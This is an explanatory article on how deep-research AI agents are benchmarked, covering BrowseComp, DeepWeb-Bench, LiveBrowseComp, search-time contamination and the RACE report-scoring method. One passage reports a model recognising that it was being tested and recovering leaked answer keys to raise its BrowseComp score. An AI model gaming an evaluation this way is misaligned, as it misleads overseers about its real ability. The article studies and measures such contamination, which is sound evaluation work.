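# Evaluating deep-research AI agents against professional work

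## What a deep-research agent does and what an evaluation must check

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes an open question, plans how to investigate it, searches and reads sources over many steps, and writes a report with citations. A language model does the reasoning and writing, and ordinary software lets it search, open web pages and often run code. People use these agents to survey a scientific field, compare competing products or check a company's background before a deal. Judging the result is harder than marking an exam, because two good reports on the same question can differ in their structure, their sources and sometimes their conclusion.

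Google released Deep Research in its Gemini assistant on 11 December 2024 (Android Authority, 2024), and OpenAI released a product of the same name on 2 February 2025. Perplexity and Grok launched theirs soon afterwards. Google's first example of a user, in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, was a graduate student preparing a presentation. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised a report "at the level of a research analyst" for people working in fields such as finance, policy and engineering. By April 2026 Google was addressing businesses too. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) suggested that developers could set the agent to run every night and have due diligence reports ready for analysts by morning.

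Comparing these agents to analysts makes commercial sense because companies already pay analysts to write cited reports, and the time saved is easy to advertise. OpenAI said its agent does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. The comparison also implies a standard, because buyers of analyst-level reports can reasonably ask whether an analyst's employer would accept them.

### One request, stage by stage

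Suppose a company that makes electric cargo bikes wants to know whether to start selling in a neighbouring country. It asks for a market-entry memo, a few pages on the size of the market, the competitors, the rules and whether to go ahead. The memo is the deliverable, the finished product that a client or employer would receive. The company and all its figures are invented.

The agent begins with a plan. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a system that breaks the request into smaller tasks, shows the user the plan for correction, and works out which tasks can run at the same time. Here, the agent can research import rules and competitors at the same time, but it needs sales and prices before it can estimate revenue. Other developers use more components for planning. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) describes a system in which several planning agents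 each do some quick reading and propose a structure. Another component merges the proposals, a critic looks for missing questions, and a reviser fills the gaps. The finished plan lists the scope, the questions, the required cases and some initial source leads for every section. The system doesn't change the plan during the research, so a topic that no section covers, such as subsidies for bike buyers, may never come up again.

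Next, the agent sends a query, receives a list of titles and short extracts, opens the pages that look useful and changes its approach if they don't help. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this process as a loop in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. The agent keeps a research state made up of its current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. At each step it picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyze, synthesize), and the output updates the state. After the last step, it generates the report from the final state. A small early mistake, such as a misread figure, can affect every later step because it enters the state from which each one starts.

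The agent then finds sources that disagree. A trade association counted 40,000 cargo bikes sold last year, and a statistics office counted 25,000. Both counts are right, but the association's includes bikes without a motor, which the company does not make, so the memo needs the lower figure. The LongCat system relies partly on editors to resolve such conflicts. Research agents each write one section in parallel, and software joins the sections. A global editor then reads the whole draft and marks repetitions and conflicts, and local editors rewrite the affected passages. But the editors work with the facts and citations already in the draft, so if neither of the conflicting sections explains what its source counted, they can notice the conflict but cannot settle it.

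The agent then calculates the size of the market and the company's share. At an average price of €5,000, sales of 25,000 bikes make a market of €125 million. The company expects a tenth of that, or €12.5 million a year, but needs €15 million to cover the cost of entry, so the answer is no. If sales are 40,000 bikes instead, the market is €200 million, the company's share is €20 million, and the answer is yes. Some agents, including OpenAI's, run code for these calculations, which helps prevent arithmetic errors but doesn't correct a wrong input.

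Finally, the agent writes the memo and attaches its sources. OpenAI's agent can cite specific sentences or passages, so the reader doesn't have to search a long page. But some of the most important numbers, such as the €12.5 million, have not been published anywhere. Readers can check that estimate only if the memo shows the sales figure, price and assumed share used to calculate it.

### Finding a fact and writing a report

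"How many electric cargo bikes did shops in this country sell last year?" is a much narrower request than the memo. Researchers often call answering such questions deep search. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines deep search and deep research, and gives both kinds of agent the same three actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop.

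A deep-search agent receives a question $q$ and chooses each action based on the history of its earlier actions and their results. It ends with an answer $\hat{y}$ and a set of evidence. A deep-research agent uses the same actions to gather a pool of documents $D = \{d_1, \ldots, d_n\}$, from which the model generates a report, $r = f_\theta(q, D)$. Yu and colleagues judge the report on factual grounding $G(r, D)$, consistency across sources $C(r, D)$ and completeness for the task $U(r, q)$, all of which a good report needs.

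Deep search and deep research fail in different ways. A deep-search agent may stop too early or rely on search-result snippets without opening the page. For deep research, Yu and colleagues look for reports that ignore contradictions between sources, fill gaps with claims the evidence does not support, or drift from the request as material accumulates.

Their definition doesn't cover the quality of the documents the agent gathered. Grounding and consistency both compare the report with those documents, which may be poor. If the agent opened only the trade association's page, a memo based on the figure of 40,000 bikes could agree perfectly with its evidence and still lead the company into the wrong market. An evaluation therefore has to check what the agent gathered and what it missed, as well as how it used what it found.

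*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a task as deep research if it involves many pieces of information and needs real reasoning to find, process or combine them. As a rule of thumb, it would take an ideal human expert more than ten minutes. The task doesn't have to produce a long report. One example is listing every Oscar-winning film that runs 80 to 95 minutes and is based on a book by a woman. A similar request wouldn't count as deep research if a web page already had the list, so the difficulty depends on what is online. The paper separates producing claims from writing them up, and tests only the claims because grading prose mixes style with substance.

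That is a fair reason for a cleaner test, but a list of claims leaves out the memo's emphasis, caveats and order, all of which a manager acts on. The disagreement also changes what counts as evidence about these agents. GAIA, a set of multi-step questions with short answers, tests deep research under Java and colleagues' definition, while Yu and colleagues count its tasks as deep search. The narrower usage fits professional work better, since the client is paying for a report.

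Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, add that a test designer can make deep search harder by chaining more questions together, whereas the sub-questions in deep research have to serve one goal. The task also has to be narrow enough to finish but broad enough not to become a checklist. More than one route and more than one answer can be correct, so a grader has to recognise a correct report without requiring a particular one. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) warns that search agents that excel at finding answers may prove ineffective at research, where they need varied evidence and opposing views more than the single most likely page. A high score on BrowseComp, a well-known test of hard web searches with short answers, is therefore evidence about only one part of the memo.

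A report can also be too much of a narrative. *Analytical Search* (2026) contrasts deep research, which evaluators commonly assess on usefulness, coverage and readability, with analysis, which must be judged on correct conclusions, complete critical evidence and traceable reasoning. The contrast doesn't fully fit the cargo-bike company, which wants a readable survey and a defensible yes or no in the same document.

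### What the reader of the memo needs

Some professions have written standards for analysis. *Standard V(A) Diligence and Reasonable Basis* (2024), from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, requires a "reasonable and adequate basis" for any recommendation. The institute's companion standard on communication requires analysts to separate fact from opinion, identify and include the factors that matter, and disclose significant limitations and risks. American intelligence analysts work under similar rules. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Objectivity*, they must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate assumptions from information, analyse alternatives and show why the work matters to the customer.

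These rules apply to the memo with little adjustment, though nobody wrote them for AI or bicycles. Six requirements cover most of what the memo's reader needs, and the memo could fail any one of them while appearing to meet the others.

| Requirement | How the cargo-bike memo could fail it |
|---|---|
| Correct facts | It gives an import duty that changed last year. |
| Sound inputs and calculations | It quotes the 40,000 accurately, then uses it to size the market for electric bikes. |
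| Coverage of what matters | It omits a buyers' subsidy that ends in the spring. |
| Judgement about conflicting evidence | It prints both sales counts and never explains the gap. |
| Traceable sources | It gives the right average price and links to a page with no prices on it. |
| A usable form | It runs to forty pages, with the recommendation on page 31. |

Several sensible checks would miss the error in the second row. The cited page does contain the number 40,000, the multiplication is correct and the paragraph reads well, so a grader has to check whether the figure measures the right thing. Wang and colleagues represent a research task as a graph of evidence steps, which retrieve facts, and analysis steps, which compare or infer. An arrow from one step to another means that the later step depends on the earlier one. In the memo, the sales count and the price lead to the market's value,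 that value and the assumed share lead to the company's revenue, and the revenue leads to the recommendation. Using 40,000 as the sales count makes every step that depends on it wrong. A wrong founding date for one competitor would not affect the recommendation, but counting errors equally would give both mistakes the same importance.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that fact checks can catch unsupported statements but cannot penalise what a report leaves out. A memo of three true sentences would pass such a check. They therefore measure coverage separately and divide it into breadth and depth. The company probably needs some breadth, such as a line on every competitor, and some depth, such as a detailed account of one competitor's prices, dealers and suppliers.

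OpenAI admitted at launch that its agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. Both skills are a large part of an analyst's job. A manager might forgive a clumsy layout but send a memo back over one unexplained conflict between sources. The acceptance threshold is the quality level below which a professional would return the work, and an average over many qualities can hide whether a report reaches it.

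### The terms of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In a short-answer benchmark, each task has one brief answer, which graders check against a key. In a report benchmark, graders score the agent's whole written report. One way is to compare it with a reference report, which the benchmark's makers have chosen as the standard. DeepResearch Bench is the best-known example of this method.

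Another way is to write down what a good report should contain. Each checkable requirement is a criterion, and the full list for a task is its rubric. A rubric for the memo might include "explains why the two sales counts differ" and "gives the current import duty", with a larger weight on whichever matters more to the decision. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. *DRACO* (2026), a report benchmark from Perplexity, groups its criteria under factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citation quality. It has no separate heading for calculation or for handling conflicts, so their influence on the score depends on how many criteria test them.

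Reading thousands of reports by hand is expensive, so most developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. In *DRACO*, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet and adds a short justification.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The LongCat team's arrangement of planners, researchers and editors is a harness. The same model may write a different report in a different harness, so a score applies to the model and harness together.

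An LLM judge needs checking against people, but its overall agreement rate with them can make it look more reliable than it is. If an expert grades 100 criteria and finds 80 met and 20 unmet, a judge that agrees on 76 of the 80 and only 8 of the 20 matches the expert 84% of the time, even though it misses most of the unmet criteria.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. The judge marked 88 criteria as met (76 correctly and 12 wrongly) and 12 as unmet. Two graders who handed out marks at random in these proportions would agree on "met" with probability 0.80 × 0.88 and on "unmet" with probability 0.20 × 0.12, which comes to 0.728. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

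$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.728}{1 - 0.728} \approx 0.41$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) uses a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed with expected disagreement.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, using the expert's marks as the correct answers. Here the judge is right on 76 of 80 met criteria (95%) and 8 of 20 unmet ones (40%), so its balanced accuracy is 67.5%. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the expert 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%.

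## Web-search tests with one short correct answer

BrowseComp, which OpenAI researchers published in 2025, is a set of 1,266 questions that are hard to answer but easy to mark. Each question gives several obscure clues about a person, place, work or event, and the agent must search the web to identify it. OpenAI and Anthropic both quote BrowseComp scores when they release new models.

### Writing a question backwards

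BrowseComp's writers started with a known fact as the answer and added conditions until nothing else fitted, as *LakeQA* (2026), the paper for a later benchmark, explains. They then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and that strong models of the time, including OpenAI's own deep research agent, got the question wrong. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) describes a Chinese counterpart built in the same way. Its ten expert writers typically combined at least two kinds of condition, such as a date and a place.

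Suppose a writer starts with Ilse Marwick, an invented designer of cargo bikes. The writer reads about her life, picks facts that appear on different pages, and leaves out her name and anything that would lead straight to it:

> Which bicycle designer trained as a boatbuilder, won a prize at a regional trade fair in the 1990s, founded a company that was named after a wading bird and closed within six years, and later taught at a school in a town with a lighthouse?

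A little arithmetic explains why there are four clues. Say that $N$ other people have designed bicycles and that a share $p_i$ of them fits clue $i$. If the clues are independent, the expected number of other designers who fit all $k$ clues is

$$N \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Suppose there are 2,400 other designers, of whom 1 in 40 fits the first clue, 1 in 12 the second and 1 in 10 the third. The expected number who fit all three is 0.5, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them is also a correct answer. A fourth clue that fits 1 in 25 reduces the expected number to 0.02. Real question writers don't know these shares and must estimate them, so they can never be quite certain that an answer is unique.

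The agent can't search for all four clues at once, because no page contains them all. The best clue to start with is probably the company name. The agent can look for bicycle makers named after herons, egrets or curlews, list their founders and investigate each one. It may open a hundred pages before it reaches Marwick. Once it has her name, it can confirm the answer with four look-ups, and the grader only has to compare one name with the answer key.

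Agents often settle on a candidate who matches some of the clues but not others. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a proposal for changing how websites serve AI agents, reports this error in 30 of the 63 failures it analyzes on questions of this type. All 30 wrong answers included at least one citation.

### How the scores work and where they stand

The grader, usually a language model, compares the agent's final answer with the key and ignores harmless differences such as a missing middle name. The score is the share of questions the agent gets right. An answer that matches three clues out of four earns no partial credit, and "I could not find this person" counts as wrong. An agent that is 10% sure of a name would therefore score 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt instead, though a client would usually prefer the admission.

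Testers sometimes run each question several times, which gives two different scores. If $c_i$ is the number of correct answers in four attempts at question $i$, and there are $n$ questions, then

$$\text{avg@4} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{4}, \qquad \text{pass@4} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i \geq 1]$$

A question that the agent answers correctly in one of four attempts adds a quarter of a point to the avg@4 total and a full point to the pass@4 total. Pass@4 is therefore always at least as high as avg@4, and often much higher.

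GAIA (2023) tests general assistant work that often needs other tools as well as web browsing. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, describe reported GAIA scores as largely saturated, meaning the best systems score too close to the top for the test to separate them.

BrowseComp scores are also nearing the maximum. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected scores from the developers' own documents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents worked on each question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%. In September, OpenAI released a stronger model, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as state of the art at browsing. A score of 93.3% leaves about 85 questions marked wrong. A few dozen wrong or ambiguous answer keys would account for a good part of those, so small differences between the leading models' scores are now weak evidence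 of differences in their ability to search.

### Asking for 64 answers at once

DeepWeb-Bench, published by Xie and colleagues in May 2026, also uses short, checkable answers, but each task asks for many of them, and most require a calculation. Each of the 100 tasks is a table with eight rows for subjects, such as Chinese carmakers, and eight columns for questions about them. One column asks for a value that a primary document states directly. Four require a calculation from several published numbers, and two ask for a projection or the outcome of a hypothetical change. The remaining column tests what the agent does when sources conflict or no reliable source exists.

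On average, each cell's reference answer draws on 3.2 web pages from 2.4 independent publishers, and a cell that needs a calculation takes 2.8 steps. The grader gives 1 for a value and derivation within tolerance, 0.5 for a partly correct answer, 0.25 for a marginally relevant attempt and 0 for anything else. When a company doesn't disclose a figure, the right answer is "not available", and an agent that gives and justifies this answer scores 1. A wide range with an estimation method scores 0.5, and any precise number scores 0. This removes BrowseComp's incentive to guess, at least for those cells.

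GPT-5.5 scored highest of nine models, at 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.8%. Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, at 16.8%. Newer models may well do better. The time limit may also have lowered scores. Each agent had 200 tool calls and 30 minutes per task, or about three calls and 28 seconds per cell, and cells still empty at the end scored 0.

One of the failures resembles the use of the wrong sales count in the cargo-bike memo. The task was to calculate the gross profit that the carmaker BYD earns on each vehicle. The correct method multiplies revenue from cars (602 billion yuan) by the profit margin on cars (20.2%) and divides by 4.27 million deliveries, which gives about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three numbers in the right sources but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan. Those figures give about 36,800 yuan, which is 29% too high, although Xie and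 colleagues describe the result as 34% too low. The error is easy to see because the agent had to show its derivation.

Two annotators also sorted 500 failing cells by cause. The agent had failed to find an available source in 14% of the failures by the four strongest models and 12% of those by the other five. The strong models' most common problem was a faulty or unfinished derivation (31%), while the weaker models most often gave a precise number that no source supported (38%). Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck, which goes further than their evidence. Seven of the eight columns require more than retrieval, so most failures would probably have other causes even if the searching were poor. The nine models averaged only 32.8% in the one column that requires just a directly stated value, compared with 26.1% in the columns that require a calculation, so finding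 the right document within the time limit was evidently hard too.

### What a short answer shows about professional work

Neither test covers everything that the reader of the cargo-bike memo needs.

| Requirement | BrowseComp | DeepWeb-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | One per question | 64 values per task |
| Sound inputs and calculations | Seldom needed | Needed in most cells |
| Coverage of what matters | The question names the target | The table sets the scope |
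| Judgement about conflicting evidence | Only to rule out candidates | One column in eight |
| Traceable sources | No marks | The grader checks the derivation |
| A usable form | No marks | No marks |

BrowseComp mainly measures persistence and retrieval, which are real research skills. The agent has to keep going after twenty useless pages, change its queries sensibly and recognise the right page when it appears. But every clue in a BrowseComp question is relevant, whereas the agent writing the memo has to work out for itself that subsidies are worth looking into.

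These tests also mostly don't require an agent to weigh sources. A BrowseComp question has one right answer, and a candidate either fits the clues or doesn't, whereas the memo's two sales counts were both right. DeepWeb-Bench does test how an agent handles conflicting sources, but its designers chose the companies and questions, and choosing those would be a large part of the job in a consulting project. It also weights all 64 cells equally, whether or not a decision would depend on them.

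Yu and colleagues point out that a correct answer may not come from valid reasoning, and that it is hard to tell from a wrong one what failed. An agent might name Marwick after checking all four clues, or after checking one and guessing.

These tests are still useful. Grading is quick and close to objective, since two people checking a name against an answer key will rarely disagree, whereas grading a report takes a long list of criteria and a judge who can apply them. Developers can run a thousand questions after every change to a model and trust that a five-point rise is real. The tests also measure retrieval, which every report depends on. If a memo needs 20 facts and the agent has a 95% chance of finding each one, it finds all 20 only 36% of the time, assuming the searches are independent. Most facts in a memo are much easier to find than Ilse Marwick, but an agent that gives up early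 will eventually miss an important one.

The developers of these tests have not established how well a BrowseComp score predicts the quality of a report. Xie and colleagues did not compare their scores with graded reports, and neither did *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which compares short-answer tests with one another. The four models that appear in both papers provide weak evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the lowest BrowseComp score of the four (61.4%) and the highest DeepWeb-Bench score (28.7%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest BrowseComp score (69.3%) and comes third on DeepWeb-Bench (28.0%). The top three are within a point of each other on DeepWeb-Bench and the harnesses differed, so this is far from enough to show that the two abilities are unrelated, but it does make it risky to assume that a model that searches better also analyzes better.

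### Searching or remembering

A model that read about Ilse Marwick during training could recognise her from the clues and use the web only to confirm the name. *LiveBrowseComp* investigates how often this happens, using three experiments and then a new set of questions.

In the first experiment, MiniMax M2.5 had no search tools but still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Search tools raised its score by 28.5 points to 73.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered only 20.4% from memory, but search added 49.4 points, for a similar total of 69.8%. For a company that wants an agent to research a new market, the gain from search probably matters more than the total score.

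The second experiment kept the search tools but removed every document that supported the right answer. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test in which agents search a fixed library instead of the live web. Six models averaged 26.1% without search, but 6.2% when they searched the library with those documents removed. The researchers conclude that agents use search largely to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they can't confirm them.

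At least part of that fall may have a more charitable explanation. The library still contained misleading documents that looked relevant, and a careful analyst who read them and found no support for a hunch might drop it. BrowseComp's scoring would count that as a failure. In *From Crawled to Published*, an agent sometimes reported that it could not find anyone who met every condition, and it also received no credit. It would help to know how many of the lost answers in the blocked library were admissions that the agent had found no answer, and how many were wrong names.

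For the third experiment, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. More than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had read, and the share passed 60% later in the search. People also search by forming a guess and testing it, so this alone isn't alarming. It is more worrying that after the agents retrieved a document supporting the right answer, the evidence appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time across the four models measured.

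The new benchmark is meant to stop models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the set. They drew the facts from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events that a model might have learned about in a recent update. To check that each answer was unique, they had several language models propose alternatives and asked people to test those against the clues. They also gave every question to three people and discarded it if any of them solved it within half an hour.

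Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new test. With tools, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp in the same harness. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but its detailed results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points. To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both tests to a separate group of people, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is good evidence that memory accounts for much of the difference in the models' scores, though the question writers had trained on BrowseComp specifically to match its difficulty.

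The effect on rankings was smaller than the paper suggests. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the top three places on both. Much of the change in order came from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. BrowseComp therefore seems to overstate how well agents can search for unfamiliar facts but still give a fair idea of which agents search best.

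For the cargo-bike company, an agent's absolute score matters as much as its ranking. The company's memo depends on this year's import duty and sales, and a model trained on last year's figures may search for pages that confirm them.

### When the answers are on the web

Memory is a problem even if nobody has published the questions. Search-time contamination is a separate problem, in which the agent finds the test's questions, answers or source passages on the web during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished three levels of severity and wrote a detector for each.

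- **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search results include addresses that reveal a test's name or question numbers, such as a dataset page. The detector looks for known patterns in the addresses.
- **Question-context leakage.** The agent retrieves the wording of the question or the passage behind it, without the answer. The detector finds the longest run of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length.
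- **Explicit answer leakage.** The agent retrieves the question and its correct answer together. Here a language model reads the page and decides whether it gives direct evidence for the answer.

The middle level doesn't fit BrowseComp well. It includes finding the article a question was based on, which is often the intended solution in a web-search test. In BrowseComp, only a page that repeats the question's wording would be suspicious.

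The experiments used six sets of medical questions, many taken from exams that revision websites copy freely. The main agent was Tongyi Deep Research, an open model whose full search history is visible. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it retrieved the explicit answer to 24% of the questions. The agent's provisional answer was correct in 19% of these cases when it found the leaked answer, and in 79% one turn later.

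The overall inflation was much smaller, at up to 4% according to Wang and colleagues. The reason is that an agent often knows the answer anyway. If a share $\lambda$ of questions leak, and accuracy is $a_{\text{leak}}$ on those and would have been $a_{\text{clean}}$ without the leak, the score rises by

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

On MedMCQA, the agent got 95% of the leaked questions right. It got 84% right where only the test's name or web address had turned up, which is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy without the leak. The estimated inflation is 0.24 × (95 − 84), or a little under 3 points. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, but it scored only 2 points higher with web search (99%) than without it (97%).

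The 4% figure comes from 149 biology, chemistry and medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. It appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no benchmark page turned up (20.8%). That comparison assumes the two groups were equally difficult, which is doubtful because on two of the other tests the agent did better on the questions without benchmark pages. The exact figure is therefore not very reliable. The formula does suggest that leaks matter most on hard tests, where the agent would otherwise have got the question wrong.

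BrowseComp's answers have also leaked onto the public web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that they appear in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, which a model taking the test can come across in its search results. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had taken its answers to 11 of the 1,266 problems from benchmark materials. In two of these cases, the model had identified the test and recovered the answer key.

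Anthropic then blocked the leaking pages and ran the 11 problems again, and the model still solved eight of them. Losing the other three lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. This small correction covers only the cases that Anthropic detected. After improving its detector, the company found three more cases in the single-agent results.

### The remedies and what they cost

Blocking known pages and reading the search logs is the least disruptive remedy, because the questions and the live web stay the same. But a page can be blocked only after someone finds the leak, and the remedy requires full logs. Wang and colleagues note that commercial agents usually return a summary and a list of addresses without the queries or intermediate steps, so outsiders can't audit them as Anthropic audited its own model.

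Writing fresh questions, as the LiveBrowseComp team did, is the most direct way to stop models from answering from memory. It takes a lot of work, because every question needs a writer, three people to attempt it and several more to check it. The benefit fades as new models train on newer data, and replacing the questions makes it harder to compare scores from year to year. Fresh questions also do little against search-time contamination once they are public, and anyone can download LiveBrowseComp from the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. Recent earthquakes and obscure video games suit this purpose, but they are not much like the subjects that professionals research.

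A fixed document collection gives every agent the same pages and lets testers remove any that contain the answers. It can also be much faster to search. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues cut the waiting time for searches 233-fold by training agents on local collections, and those agents did as well on the live web as agents trained there. This suggests that a collection can imitate the web for training, but it doesn't show that testing finished agents on a fixed collection would rank them in the same order as testing them on the web. A fixed collection also leaves out many difficulties of real research, including dead links, pages that block automated visitors and search results full of marketing. Agents can also still answer some questions from memory, as the 26.1% average without search on BrowseComp-Plus shows.

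Restricting an agent to reputable sources is not enough to prevent leaks either. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had a leakage rate of 0% on the exam questions, compared with 60% for Gemini. But Valyu's rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

Private test sets keep the questions off the web. Wang and colleagues also suggest a partial version, in which researchers register for access and agree not to redistribute the material. Outsiders can't check a private set for wrong answers or for clues that fit two people, so readers have to trust whoever holds the questions. Private sets are also expensive to build and maintain. Even if the questions stay secret, a model can still answer from memory if it knows the underlying fact.

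Perplexity's WANDR benchmark re-checks answers against live pages. This suits facts that change, because an agent that finds the current figure could be marked wrong against an outdated answer key. But an agent could still copy a leaked answer and pass, as long as a live page supports it. The results are also harder to reproduce. If a cargo-bike maker changes a price between the agent's visit and the grader's, a correct answer may be marked wrong, and a second run may give a different score.

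## Scoring a report by comparison with a reference report

A market-entry memo can't be graded against an answer key, so DeepResearch Bench (Du, Xu et al., 2025), a set of 100 research tasks, scores each report against a reference report on the same question. The method is called RACE, short for Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation. Other papers have since adopted it, including *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*.

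### Where the 100 tasks come from

Du and colleagues wanted the mix of subjects in their 100 tasks to match what people ask about. They started with 96,147 queries to a chatbot with web search, and had a language model pick out those that needed several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report. This left 44,019 queries, which the model sorted into 22 fields such as finance, software and transportation. They divided the tasks among the fields in proportion to the number of queries in each. Half of the tasks are in Chinese and half in English.

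People with a PhD or long experience in a field wrote the tasks to test the agents' limits. The questions therefore reflect what experts find challenging rather than what users asked, although the subjects do reflect demand. Each field has only four or five tasks on average, too few to show that an agent is good at finance, for example.

### From two reports to one number

Suppose one of the tasks is to write the cargo-bike company's memo. Before any scoring, a language model removes the citations and the list of sources, because Du and colleagues found that long or complicated citations can affect the judge's scores.

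The judge then reads the task, without the memo, and decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights. The judge's instructions include an example quite similar to the memo, a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. That example gives 0.30 to comprehensiveness, 0.35 to depth, 0.20 to instruction-following and 0.15 to readability.

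Next, the judge writes criteria for each dimension and assigns them weights that add up to 1 within the dimension. One criterion for the memo might be whether it covers import rules and subsidies. Finally, the judge reads the memo and the reference report together and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion.

If $s_{d,k}(R)$ is report $R$'s score on criterion $k$ of dimension $d$, $w_{d,k}$ is the weight of that criterion and $W_d$ is the weight of the dimension, the report's total is

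$$S(R) = \sum_{d} W_d \sum_{k} w_{d,k}\, s_{d,k}(R)$$

and the final score, as a percentage, is

$$\text{RACE} = 100 \times \frac{S(\text{target})}{S(\text{target}) + S(\text{reference})}$$

With the weights from the charging-station example, the judge might score the memo like this:

| Dimension | Weight | Memo | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 9 |
| Depth | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
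| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 9 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The memo's final score is 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0), or 47.4%. A benchmark score is the average of the final scores over all tasks.

A score of 50 means that the judge rated the two reports equally. Differences look small on this scale. If the memo's total rose from 7.2 to 8.2, its final score would rise only from 47.4 to 50.6. Du and colleagues suggest reading scores of 45 and 50 like human marks of 90 and 100, but this understates the gap, because a report with a final score of 45 has earned 45/55 of the reference's marks, or 82%.

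High scores are also hard to reach. To get a result of 60, a report must score 1.5 times as high as the reference. Since no report can score above 10, this is possible only if the judge gives the reference 6.67 or less. If the reference scores 8.0, even a perfect report gets only 55.6. This maximum can change because the judge scores the reference again alongside each new report and may give it a lower score next to a better one.

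### Why the judge sees two reports

In early experiments, Du and colleagues had the judge score reports one at a time. It tended to give them all high marks, which hid real differences in quality, so they added the reference.

Later work suggests that scoring reports one at a time can still separate systems clearly. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) scored nine systems this way, and the best received 8.51 while the next received 7.53. The spread alone doesn't prove that the order was right. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that language models without a rubric were better at comparing reports than at scoring each one separately. This supports the use of references less than it seems to, because many of the rankings the test treated as correct came from RACE itself, and human reviewers removed only those they completely disagreed with.

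### How well the scores match expert opinion

To validate RACE, Du and colleagues collected reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks. Three annotators scored all four reports on each task. More than 70 people took part, all with a master's degree and relevant knowledge, and none handled more than three tasks.

Four reports make six pairs per task, or 300 pairs in all. The main measure is how often RACE and the annotators' average scores favoured the same report in a pair. Du and colleagues also tried several variants of the method:

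| Method | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.3% |
| No weights | 71.1% |
| Target and reference in reverse order | 69.6% |
| The same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| No reference report | 66.6% |
| A plain instruction to score the report | 58.9% |

The reference report makes a larger difference than any other component. The task-specific weights make almost no difference, although the method devotes a whole step to them. Swapping the order of the two reports lowers the result by nearly two points, which suggests that the judge's marks depend partly on which report it reads first.

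The annotators agreed with one another 68.4% of the time, so RACE, at 71%, seems to match people slightly better than they match each other. That comparison may overstate how good RACE is, because averaging three people's scores cancels some of their individual errors, and a judge can therefore agree with the average quite often without being better than any of the three. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so 71% is a modest result.

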